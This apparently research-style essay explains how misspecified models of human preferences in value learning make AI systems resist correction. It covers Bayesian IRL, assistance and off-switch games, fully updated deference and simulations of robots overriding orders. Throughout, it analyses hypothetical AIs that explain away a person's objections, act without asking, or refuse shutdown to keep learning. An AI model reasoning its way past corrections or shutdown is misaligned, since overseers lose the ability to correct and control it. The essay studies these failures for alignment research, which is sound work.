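# Model misspecification in value learning: how a confidently wrong model of a person's preferences resists correction

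## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and what it means for the model to be wrong

In value learning, an AI system infers what a person wants from what the person says and does, then acts on that inference. The approach appeals to researchers because people are bad at writing down their own preferences. But the data never include the preferences themselves, only behaviour such as a choice, an order or a push on a robot's arm, so the system has to assume something about how preferences lead to behaviour.

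In statistics, a model is misspecified when one of its assumptions is wrong and no adjustment within the model can fix the error. An AI with a misspecified model of a person can grow more certain of a false conclusion as it receives more evidence. A correction is any instruction, objection, push or shutdown command by which a person tries to change what the AI does. The AI interprets corrections using the same model as it does other data, so it may treat an objection as a slip, a bias or noise.

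### Bayes' rule and its three assumptions

Much of the formal work on value learning is Bayesian. Let θ, the preference parameter, stand for whatever the person wants and the AI does not know, and let D stand for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the AI's updated probability for each candidate θ:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) P(θ′)

The right-hand side contains three assumptions. P(θ) is the prior, the AI's probabilities before it sees the evidence. P(D | θ) is the human model, which gives the probability of this behaviour if the person had preferences θ. Statisticians call it the likelihood. The sum runs over the hypothesis space, the set of candidate preferences that the AI considers. The left-hand side is the posterior. Since the denominator only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, the rule compares the candidates only with each other.

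### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy choice

A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead tries to infer the reward function behind observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in a 2000 paper. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function that an artificial agent could use.

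Behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good and therefore fits anything a person might do, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out. Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit by requiring the observed behaviour to earn more reward than its alternatives by a margin. Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidates and places a probability distribution over them. It uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior over rewards with a model of how behaviour depends on reward, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out.

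Early IRL assumed that people act optimally. Taken literally, this means that a single slip by the person rules out their true preferences for good. The common repair is to model a noisily rational person, who picks better options more often, but not always:

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′; θ))

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of option a to someone with preferences θ, later consequences included, and β is the inverse temperature, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (Some authors write the formula with the inverse of this β.)

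Suppose a person is choosing between tea and coffee, and an AI considers two hypotheses: tea is worth one unit more to this person than coffee, or one unit less. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73, and someone who prefers coffee picks tea with probability 0.27. If the AI starts from even odds, seeing the person choose tea once raises its confidence that they prefer tea to 73%. If it assumed β = 5, the same choice would raise its confidence to 99.3%. At β = 0, people choose at random, so the AI learns nothing from the choice.

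An AI rarely knows β, and the harm from getting it wrong depends on the hypothesis space. Suppose the person has β = 1 but the AI assumes 5. If the AI considers value gaps of every size, it can explain the behaviour perfectly with a gap one fifth as large, because only the product of β and reward affects choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong level of randomness amounts to a rescaled reward, as long as the hypothesis space still contains the rescaled version. The ranking of the drinks stays the same, but a comparison between the drink and something outside the model, such as the price of a cup, may be wrong. An AI that considers only gaps of exactly one unit cannot rescale the gap, so it becomes overconfident too quickly.

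The formula also assumes that the person is only trying to do the task, but people behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had sixty people move through a grid to a goal. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, others for how well a partner did after watching them. On the trials where some routes could signal the goal more clearly than others, people who were showing took the clearer route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. The wrong human model did no harm here. In a second experiment, a standard IRL algorithm learned more from the people who were showing, even though it assumed they were just doing the task.

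### When no hypothesis fits

A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if none does. Steinhardt uses this definition in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, and economists use it too. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), for example, requires a single parameter to match the true outcomes of every action that an agent can take. In value learning, either the model of human behaviour or the hypothesis space can be misspecified. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) treat these two problems separately in *Should Robots be Obedient?* A robot can misjudge how rational a person is, and its model can also leave out features of the world that the person cares about.

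A badly wrong prior is a different problem, and usually a milder one. If the AI in the tea example (with β = 1) began by giving the tea hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, fourteen more cups of tea than of coffee would bring it to even odds. If it began at exactly zero, no number of cups would help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero. Giving the true hypothesis a prior of zero therefore has the same effect as leaving it out of the hypothesis space. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme case of a prior with all its weight on one value, where the posterior always equals the prior.

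Steinhardt distinguishes misspecification from overfitting, where a model has too little data for its complexity and fits the noise, because more data does not fix misspecification. Steinhardt's example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather, even though people want cold drinks on warm days. Without temperature, the model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with it, or infer that buyers barely care which drink they get. It may still predict sales well on days like those in the data. But value learning aims to identify the preference itself, and good predictions do not guarantee that the model has done so.

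Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where the posterior goes when the truth is not among the candidates. In the usual summary, it settles on the candidate closest to the truth, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Here p is the true distribution and q is the candidate's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. Otherwise it is the average rate at which observations from p build up evidence against q.

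Each new observation multiplies the odds between candidates A and B by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to it. This adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds, and over many independent observations the average amount added approaches D(p‖B) − D(p‖A). After n observations, the odds for A over B are therefore roughly the prior odds times exp(n[D(p‖B) − D(p‖A)]). With enough observations, a small difference in fit produces near-certainty, even when both candidates are wrong.

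The candidate closest to the truth can still get the person's preference backwards. Suppose a person mildly prefers tea and drinks it on 60% of mornings. The AI considers only a devoted tea-drinker, who would have tea on 90% of mornings, and a mild coffee-drinker, who would have it on 40%. The divergence from the truth is 0.31 for the devoted tea-drinker and 0.08 for the mild coffee-drinker. From even odds, ten typical mornings (six teas, four coffees) leave the AI at ten to one that the person prefers coffee. After a hundred such mornings the odds are nearly ten billion to one, even though the person has chosen tea more often throughout. The coffees count heavily against the devoted tea-drinker, who would have coffee on only 10% of mornings.

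The posterior does not reveal the mistake. The AI is almost perfectly confident, yet it still expects tea on 40% of mornings when the recorded rate is 60%. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent believes that a signal appears with one of two fixed frequencies but then sees it every time. The agent becomes increasingly sure of the higher frequency, even as the unbroken run becomes less and less probable under its model. Checking the predictions against the record would expose the mismatch, but Bayes' rule does not include that check.

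The usual summary also needs qualifying. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and that it need not converge within that set. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to much richer models, again under conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which natural-looking conditions are not enough. The standard theorem also assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the data, but an AI that asks questions or acts on its conclusions influences what it sees next.

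### Assistance games and the off switch

IRL leaves open what the AI should do with the reward function it has inferred. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that learns a person wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. They proposed a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and an AI both act and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ, which only the person knows. The AI therefore does best by learning θ and acting on it, and the person has a reason to teach the AI.

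In the running example, a person makes two items and then the AI makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The AI can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the AI starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. A person who acts as if alone makes two staples, because staples are worth slightly more. An AI that assumes the person acts this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes 0.25 as its average, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person made one of each instead, they would give up 0.02 on their own turn but lead the AI to the better choice.

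The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a smaller assistance game to study when an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI has a plan whose value to the person is U, which the person knows but the AI does not. The AI can act at once, for a payoff of U, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the person either to let it proceed, for a payoff of U, or to press the off switch, for a payoff of 0.

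A rational person lets the plan go ahead exactly when U is positive or zero, so deferring earns max(U, 0) in every case. In expectation that is E[max(U, 0)], against E[U] for acting and 0 for switching off. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, deferring to a rational person is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks that U could have either sign. Suppose the AI believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting earns 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring earns 6, because the person blocks the plan in the bad case. The gain shrinks as the AI becomes surer:

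| AI's probability that U = +10 | Acting earns | Deferring earns | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

These expectations depend on the AI's beliefs, not on the true value of U. If the plan is worth −10, deferring would spare the person a loss of 10, but an AI that is 99% sure the plan is worth +10 calculates an expected gain of only 0.1 from deferring.

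A gain this small disappears if the AI expects the person to make occasional mistakes. If the person presses the wrong button 5% of the time, then at a probability of 0.6 the AI still prefers to defer, which now earns 5.5 against 2 for acting. At 0.99, deferring earns 9.4 and acting 9.8, so the AI acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider an AI that models the press as a random event unrelated to U, like a lightning strike. Such an AI never gains by deferring, however uncertain it is about U, because in its model the press carries no information.

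Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied a version where the AI learns the person's utility from their stated preferences between options. They also found that the AI must be uncertain about that utility to leave its off switch alone. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to prevent them. In these games, corrigibility depends partly on the AI not being overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", and left misspecified models to future work.

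A misspecified model can produce that overconfidence. After the hundred mornings of tea and coffee, the AI assigns a probability of about one in ten billion to the hypothesis that the person prefers tea. Suppose it is about to order a year's supply of coffee, worth +10 to someone who prefers coffee and −10 to someone who prefers tea. It would calculate that asking first gains about a billionth of a unit, which even the slightest delay would outweigh.

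## The ice cream example: how a correction is explained away

An AI that is sure enough of its conclusion has no reason to ask about it, but the person can still object unprompted. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gave an example of what might happen then in the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about assistance games by Gleave and Rachel Freedman. An AI has become convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, and you plead with it for chocolate. The plea fails, perhaps because the AI thinks "it knows the real you" and that you have a cognitive bias against admitting to such a plain taste.

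Explaining away a correction means attributing it to something other than the preference it expresses, such as error, bias or noise. Gleave adds that the plea might have worked on an AI that was still uncertain. This suggests that overconfidence is part of the problem, but it is the easier part, as an example with made-up numbers shows.

### A confident AI with a sound human model

Suppose a person prefers chocolate, but the AI starts with odds of 999 to 1 that they prefer vanilla. In the AI's human model, which is accurate, chocolate lovers ask for chocolate 95% of the time, and vanilla lovers ask for it by mistake 5% of the time. Each request for chocolate therefore multiplies the AI's odds that the person prefers chocolate by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

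| Requests for chocolate | Odds on chocolate | Probability of chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 19 to 999 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 361 to 999 | 26.5% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 999 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 130,321 to 999 | 99.2% |

After one request, the AI still believes the person prefers vanilla and treats the request as a slip, which is reasonable given its prior. After three, it believes the person prefers chocolate. Much stronger priors add little delay, because each request multiplies the odds in favor of chocolate. If the prior odds are a million to one against chocolate, five requests make it the more likely preference, and if they are a billion to one, it takes eight. The delay can still be harmful if the AI does something irreversible after the first request.

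The calculation treats the requests as independent, as if a vanilla lover who keeps asking for chocolate makes a new mistake each time. But someone who has misread the menu will keep making the same mistake. Suppose the AI thinks that a vanilla lover who has wrongly asked for chocolate once has a 50% chance of doing so the next time. The second and third requests then multiply the odds that the person prefers chocolate by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 each. After three requests, the probability is about 6%, and it takes eight requests for chocolate to become the more likely preference. If the AI thinks that such a mistake always repeats itself, all the requests count as one, and the probability stays at 1.9% however many times the person asks.

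### When the AI expects the objection

If the AI instead holds the theory from Gleave's example, it believes that vanilla lovers are embarrassed by their taste and ask for chocolate 95% of the time, just as chocolate lovers do. Each request for chocolate then multiplies the AI's odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so after a thousand requests they are still 999 to 1 for vanilla.

How badly the theory interferes depends on how common the AI thinks the embarrassment is:

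| How often the AI thinks vanilla lovers ask for chocolate | Each request multiplies the odds on chocolate by | Requests needed to make chocolate the likelier taste |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 128 |
| 95% | 1 | No number is enough |
| 97% | 0.98 | No number is enough |

At 97%, each request for chocolate makes the AI slightly more confident that the person prefers vanilla, because it thinks a vanilla lover is more likely to ask for chocolate than a chocolate lover is. A hundred such requests in a row raise the odds on vanilla from 999 to 1 to about 8,000 to 1. The AI treats a request for vanilla as evidence that the person prefers chocolate, since it expects that request from 5% of chocolate lovers and only 3% of vanilla lovers. Fourteen requests for vanilla in a row would persuade it to serve chocolate. A person who asks for chocolate 95% of the time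 and for vanilla by mistake the other 5% would also eventually persuade it, but only because of the mistakes, and after about 1,200 requests.

In the tea and coffee example, comparing the AI's predictions with the record would have exposed the error. When the AI assumes 95% for both groups, the same comparison shows no error, because the AI expects this supposed vanilla lover to ask for chocolate 95% of the time, and the person does. The model of requests is not misspecified by the statistical definition, since it reproduces their distribution exactly. But the AI has a false belief about which tastes produce the requests, and more requests cannot correct it.

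Watching what the person eats alone might correct the AI, because a bias against admitting a taste should affect what people say more than what they eat in private. If the AI thought that vanilla lovers choose chocolate only 5% of the time when alone, three private helpings of chocolate would change its mind, even though a thousand requests would not. But an AI that is 99.9% sure has little reason to look. If the right flavour is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, it expects to gain only 0.002 from learning the truth for certain. It could also explain away the private choices by supposing that the person keeps up the pretence when alone.

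The trouble here comes from the AI's wrong model of the person, not from the person's irrationality. Freedman and Gleave examined the off-switch game when people make mistakes, such as wrongly ordering a shutdown 10% of the time. A commenter replied that they should have put more weight on misspecification. The commenter argued that an irrational person is mostly not a problem as long as the AI knows exactly how that person is irrational and its prior gives some probability to their actual values. If vanilla lovers really did ask for chocolate as often as chocolate lovers do, the AI would be right to learn nothing from the request.

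Some wrong models of a person make an AI too obedient instead. An AI that believes people never make mistakes will switch to chocolate after a single mistaken request. Freedman and Gleave describe the same effect in the off-switch game. An AI that wrongly believes the person is perfectly rational will still defer, but if the person mistakenly approves a subtly harmful plan, the AI will take the approval as proof that the plan is good. A wrong model makes an AI resist correction only if the model overestimates how likely people are to object when they have nothing to object to.

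### When chocolate is not an option

The AI may also have left chocolate out of its hypothesis space, which might contain only vanilla and strawberry. It must then treat every request for chocolate as a slip by someone who prefers one of those two. If it thinks both groups make this slip equally often, the requests never change its beliefs. If it thinks strawberry lovers make it 4% of the time and vanilla lovers 1%, each request multiplies the odds on strawberry by four. If the odds start at 999 to 1 for vanilla, the AI will consider strawberry more likely after five requests, even though the person asked for chocolate each time.

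Unlike the theory about embarrassment, this error shows up in the record. The AI expects a request for chocolate at most 4% of the time, so it should give ten in a row a probability of at most about one in a hundred trillion. As with the tea and coffee, Bayes' rule does not use this sign that the model is wrong.

Confidence alone therefore delays a correction, while a wrong human model or a missing hypothesis can block it. In those cases, starting out uncertain may not help. If the AI had started at even odds but believed that both groups ask for chocolate 95% of the time, the requests would have left it at even odds. It would also have had no reason to ask the person, since it would have expected to learn nothing from the answer.

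The person might try to correct the theory itself by telling the AI that nobody is embarrassed about vanilla, but the AI could take this as just what an embarrassed vanilla lover would say. The commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* described the general limitation. An assistance game lets people correct the AI's beliefs about its objective, but the commenter wanted an AI that people could correct at every level, including how it forms those beliefs. The commenter suspected that researchers lack the mathematical tools to define such an AI, and that Bayesian uncertainty about values might even be counterproductive.

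### The problem of fully updated deference

Gleave brought up the ice cream example while discussing an older objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call it the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them, because they know something it doesn't. But it could learn what they know. Once it has learned everything it can, or "fully updated", it no longer has that reason to defer.

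Scott Alexander gives an example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI thinks it equally likely that humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it now picks red paperclips or yellow staples, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes an even mix, it gets half the possible value for certain. Accepting shutdown and leaving humans to pursue what they want is better if humans alone would achieve more than half of what the AI could achieve by serving the right goal. If a million goals remained possible instead of two, the AI's guess would be far less likely to be right, so it would do better to defer even if humans were quite ineffective.

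MIRI objects that the AI can instead refuse to shut down, find out whether humans want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make the right one. By the AI's own calculation, this achieves all of the possible value, so shutdown is worse unless humans would do equally well without it. The AI has this reason to stay switched on even before it learns the answer, as long as it can foresee that it will.

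This option doesn't arise in the original off-switch game because that game lasts only one round. Freedman and Gleave extended it to 100 rounds. In their example, the AI can take one action worth −1 or another worth +1, without knowing their values. It proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut off. In a one-round game the AI would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip its turn and propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave found that letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut off" fixes this case. A person who thinks some other action might be worth taking will say "wait", so the AI can infer from an order to shut off that it has nothing to gain by staying on.

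Even without the repair, the AI in this example does not carry out the action the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave call such behaviour near-corrigible and think it might avert the worst outcomes. It offers less protection when the AI's model of the human is wrong. The AI drops the bad action because it takes the order to shut off as evidence that the action is bad, so an AI that explains the order away would go ahead with the action.

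An AI that is 99.9% sure of a person's preferences calculates the same 0.002 gain from learning more whether it is right or wrong, so the person can't tell from its confidence which it is. If it is right that they love vanilla, its refusal to accept correction may do no harm, and ignoring a mistaken order sometimes serves them better than obeying it. Gleave allows that an AI that has learned someone's preferences perfectly might not need to defer. But if the AI is wrong, the person depends on being able to correct it.

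### Can the AI end up certain and wrong?

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where researchers work on assistance games. He sent several replies to Alexander, who published them with Yudkowsky's answers. In one, Russell defends learning preferences over writing them down. He argues that if two people are asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, one who writes out a proven method for finding roots has made real progress compared with one who guesses. Yudkowsky agreed that learning is progress towards an AI that would never need correcting. But he answered that if the learning rule leads to the wrong goal, the AI will pursue that goal and resist shutdown just as if someone had programmed the goal in directly.

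Russell also argued that the AI would accept shutdown. It would begin with a weak prior and converge gradually, and as long as it could still learn more, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe. If it was only going to keep observing, and this was guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with letting it continue. If observing used scarce resources or blocked a railway line, the AI could not be sure that people would allow it, so it would have a reason to ask. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, and it can predict when that will happen.

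In the ice cream example, chocolate had a prior probability of one in a thousand, but the AI still grew surer of vanilla with each request for chocolate, though never completely certain, when it assumed that 97% of vanilla lovers would make that request. According to Russell, an AI could become completely certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every other goal a prior probability of zero. This is too reassuring, because near-certainty and a small risk of human error were enough to make the AI in the off-switch game act without asking.

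Russell also argued that an AI whose prior excludes the truth could still be useful. If it serves a slightly wrong goal that gives people 99.9% of the value they would get from the right one, they would probably be far better off than without it. This is convincing if the AI settles on a goal that close, but the AI that considers only vanilla and strawberry has no such goal available. Yudkowsky expects the gap to be enormous in practice. He says that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far enough from human values to destroy everything they care about, though this is a judgement about the state of the field and the exchange contains no proof of it. Alexander did not pick a winner, but thought the two were really disagreeing about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if that can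 happen, and Russell's works if it can't.

A participant in the discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about the reward function only matters while the AI can still learn more about it, but doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling and rejects preference uncertainty for a superintelligent AI on other grounds. Some defenders of preference uncertainty argue that the underlying problem is misspecification. If the AI's hypotheses include the person's true preferences and its human model is sound, then an AI that expects to serve the person better by staying on is probably correct, and shutting it down would be a mistake. Critics answer that people want an off switch because they doubt that they can get the hypotheses and the human model right. Both sides can accept this reasoning and still disagree about how likely designers are to get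 close enough.

### Proposed remedies

In their post, Freedman and Gleave suggest making people more reliable, so that the AI has fewer mistakes to allow for. If the AI asks only about small, simple actions, people should judge them accurately, and the AI can safely assume that people mean what they say. Freedman and Gleave point out that this takes a great deal of human attention, as with a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. The commenter also doubted that it would be safe, because a person could approve each bit that an AI sends over the internet without knowing what the whole message would do. Freedman shared this concern.

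Another commenter answered the ice cream example with a one-line list of "standard approaches": nonparametric models, which can grow more complex as data arrive; safe Bayes, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does; and having the AI consider many different models. The commenter did not say which of these would help with a false theory about embarrassment and which with a missing flavour.

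Freedman saw two broad ways to deal with a wrong human model. Researchers could make the model more accurate, using cognitive science or learning it from data. Or they could build systems that tolerate its errors, perhaps by using several human models at once, or by replacing Bayesian inference with a method that doesn't need a likelihood. Freedman leaned towards tolerance, because removing every error from a model of a person "seems categorically impossible" without fully simulating a human mind.

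## Obedience in simulation when the robot lacks features the person cares about

In a simulation, researchers know what the simulated person wants, so they can measure how much worse a robot serves that person when its model of them is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that receives orders and decides each time whether to follow them. When the robot's model left out things the person cared about, the robot overrode too many orders and could serve the person worse than a robot that simply obeyed.

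### Orders and the value of disobeying them

Milli and colleagues call their setting a supervision POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. Here the robot cannot see the person's preferences. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. The two share one reward, as in an assistance game, but the person acts only by giving orders.

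The reward is a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe an action, such as its cost or how long it takes. The preference parameter θ is the list of weights. Milli and colleagues mostly studied a simplified version in which the robot's actions don't affect later steps, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

They measured two things. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is the average reward that the robot earns beyond what following the order would have earned:

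Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot must sometimes disobey to have an advantage above 0.

A robot with a correct model does at least as well as one that always obeys. Its best policy is to average the weights over its posterior and take the action that scores highest under that average. The ordered action is always one of the options, so the robot disobeys only when it expects another action to score higher. For example, if someone's past orders show that they care mainly about price, and they then order something more expensive and slower than the alternative, the robot will probably choose the alternative.

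Milli and colleagues proved that this robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person always orders the best action, so each order rules out all the weights that would make some other action better. Every set of weights that remains favours the ordered action, and so does their average. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise bad orders, and then follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one available. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because the orders carry less information.

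All of this assumes the robot's posterior is correct. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot with a wrong prior or reward function calculates its expected gains from the wrong posterior, so disobeying can leave the person worse off.

### Orders that no set of weights can explain

Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose features are [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. Suppose the actions are turning the heating down, leaving it alone and turning it up, and the features are warmth and energy use. With weights w₁ and w₂, the actions are worth −(w₁ + w₂), 0 and w₁ + w₂. Turning the heating up is best when the sum of the weights is positive, and turning it down is best when the sum is negative. Leaving it alone is never strictly best, though it ties with the other two when the weights sum to zero.

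A person who likes the room as it is will order the robot to leave the heating alone. The robot takes whichever action is best under its estimate of the weights, and no weights make leaving the heating alone the best action, so it never follows the order. Repeating the order doesn't help because the robot, like the AI that had never considered chocolate, must treat each order as a mistake by someone who wants the room warmer or cooler.

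If the robot had a third feature for keeping the temperature steady, with a value of 1 for leaving the heating alone and 0 for changing it, a large weight on that feature would explain the order.

### Missing and extra features

In the simulations, the person cared about ten features and chose among ten actions at each step. Milli and colleagues drew the weights and feature values from Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The simulated person was noisily rational, with a temperature of 2 (an inverse temperature of 0.5). The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable, without using a prior.

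With the correct ten features, the robot earned more than it would have by obeying blindly. As it learned, this advantage rose towards the maximum and its obedience fell. Low obedience alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong, because at these settings the simulated person picks the best of the ten actions only about half the time. Even a robot that knows the weights perfectly will therefore override about half of the orders.

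Milli and colleagues then varied the number of features in the robot's model from one to about 20, while the person still cared about ten. A robot whose model was missing features obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and its advantage could be negative. Adding irrelevant features made the robot obey more, and its advantage stayed positive.

A rough calculation from the same settings shows how large the loss can be. Following every order earns about 3.3 units of reward per step. The table assumes the robot has already learned the exact weights of the features it does have.

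| Features in the robot's model | Average reward per step | Advantage over obeying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | about 0 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.4 |

With half of the features missing, the robot does no better than if it had obeyed, even though it knows everything else about the person. With only one feature, it does much worse because it always picks the action that scores highest or lowest on that feature. It never takes any of the other eight actions, whatever the person orders.

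Extra features, by contrast, make the robot more obedient at first because they give it more ways to explain an order. An order that looks like a mistake to a robot with ten features may still make sense under some weighting of 20 features. As more orders arrive, the robot learns that the irrelevant features have weights near zero, and its obedience falls to the level it would have had with the correct model. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few, an idea that nonparametric models take further.

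These simulations make the robot's task easier in some respects. The person's mistakes follow the noise model that the robot assumes. No action affects later steps, so a bad decision reduces the person's reward for only one step. The features are also independent of each other, so the robot cannot mistake a missing feature for another that varies with it, as could happen with the weather in Steinhardt's model of drink sales.

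### A wrong estimate of how reliable the person is

The robot's model of the person can also be wrong, for example about the inverse temperature, which sets how often the person makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues proved that a maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever inverse temperature it assumes. As in the tea and coffee example, a wrong value only rescales the estimated weights, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

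A Bayesian robot lacks this protection because it also has a prior over the weights, and the inverse temperature it assumes determines how quickly the person's orders outweigh that prior. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that action A is worth one unit more than B or one unit less, and starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A. The person orders B every time. If the robot assumes an inverse temperature of 5, each order multiplies the odds on B by about 148, so the robot follows the first one. If it assumes 0.5, each order multiplies the odds by only about 1.65, so the robot overrides four orders before it follows the fifth. A maximum-likelihood robot would follow the first order in both cases.

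Milli and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the popular maximum entropy IRL method works well in practice, since it amounts to maximum likelihood with an assumed inverse temperature of 1. They also point out that real people are not noisily rational. Their result covers errors in the amount of noise, but not other kinds of error, such as a robot's belief that people are embarrassed to ask for vanilla.

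A prior can also make a robot impossible to steer when the person makes no mistakes, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will place the third and the robot the fourth. The person wants both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot thinks they probably want one at the side and one on top.

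The correct shape has both blocks at the side, and the wrong one has one at the side and one on top. If the person places a block at the side, the robot assumes that someone who wanted the correct shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the wrong one would do it half the time. This doubles the odds on the correct shape, but only raises its probability from 30% to 46%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person places their block on top, the robot completes the wrong shape by putting the last one at the side. Whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, the person cannot prevent it.

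A maximum-likelihood robot would build the right shape here, since it ignores the prior and a side block is more probable if the person wants both at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the prior but change the robot's model of the person. Their robot assumes the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted one block of each kind would place theirs on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean they want both there. They prove that this works from any starting belief in games where a person can signal each goal with a different action without losing any reward, provided the person is fully rational and signals in this way.

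Simple obedience can also be safer when the AI can influence what the person says. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an AI that must match a person's preference, which is one of three, and can manipulate the person before they report it. In one model of the person, manipulation shifts the report by one place, so the AI can work backwards to the true preference. In the other, manipulation has no effect on the report. An AI that trusts the first model manipulates the person and decodes the report, expecting to earn more than 2/3. If the second model is correct, it earns −2/3, worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. An AI that leaves the person alone and does what they report earns 2/3 under either model.

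### A test for missing features

A robot with missing features may do better to obey, so Milli and colleagues looked for a way for it to detect that features are missing. Their test uses a maximum-likelihood robot's response to its first order. With only one order to explain, the robot can choose any weights that make the ordered action best, and scaling those weights up makes the order more probable, so they cap the size of the weights to stop them growing without limit. The robot therefore follows its first order whenever any weights can explain it. A Bayesian robot might not, because its prior could outweigh the order.

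The test begins with a burn-in period, ten orders long in the simulation, during which the robot obeys every order. It also checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. If it would have followed nearly all of them, the robot starts acting on its own estimate of the weights. If not, it concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The burn-in is an example of what Milli and colleagues call policy mixing, in which a robot obeys blindly some of the time, and less often as it learns.

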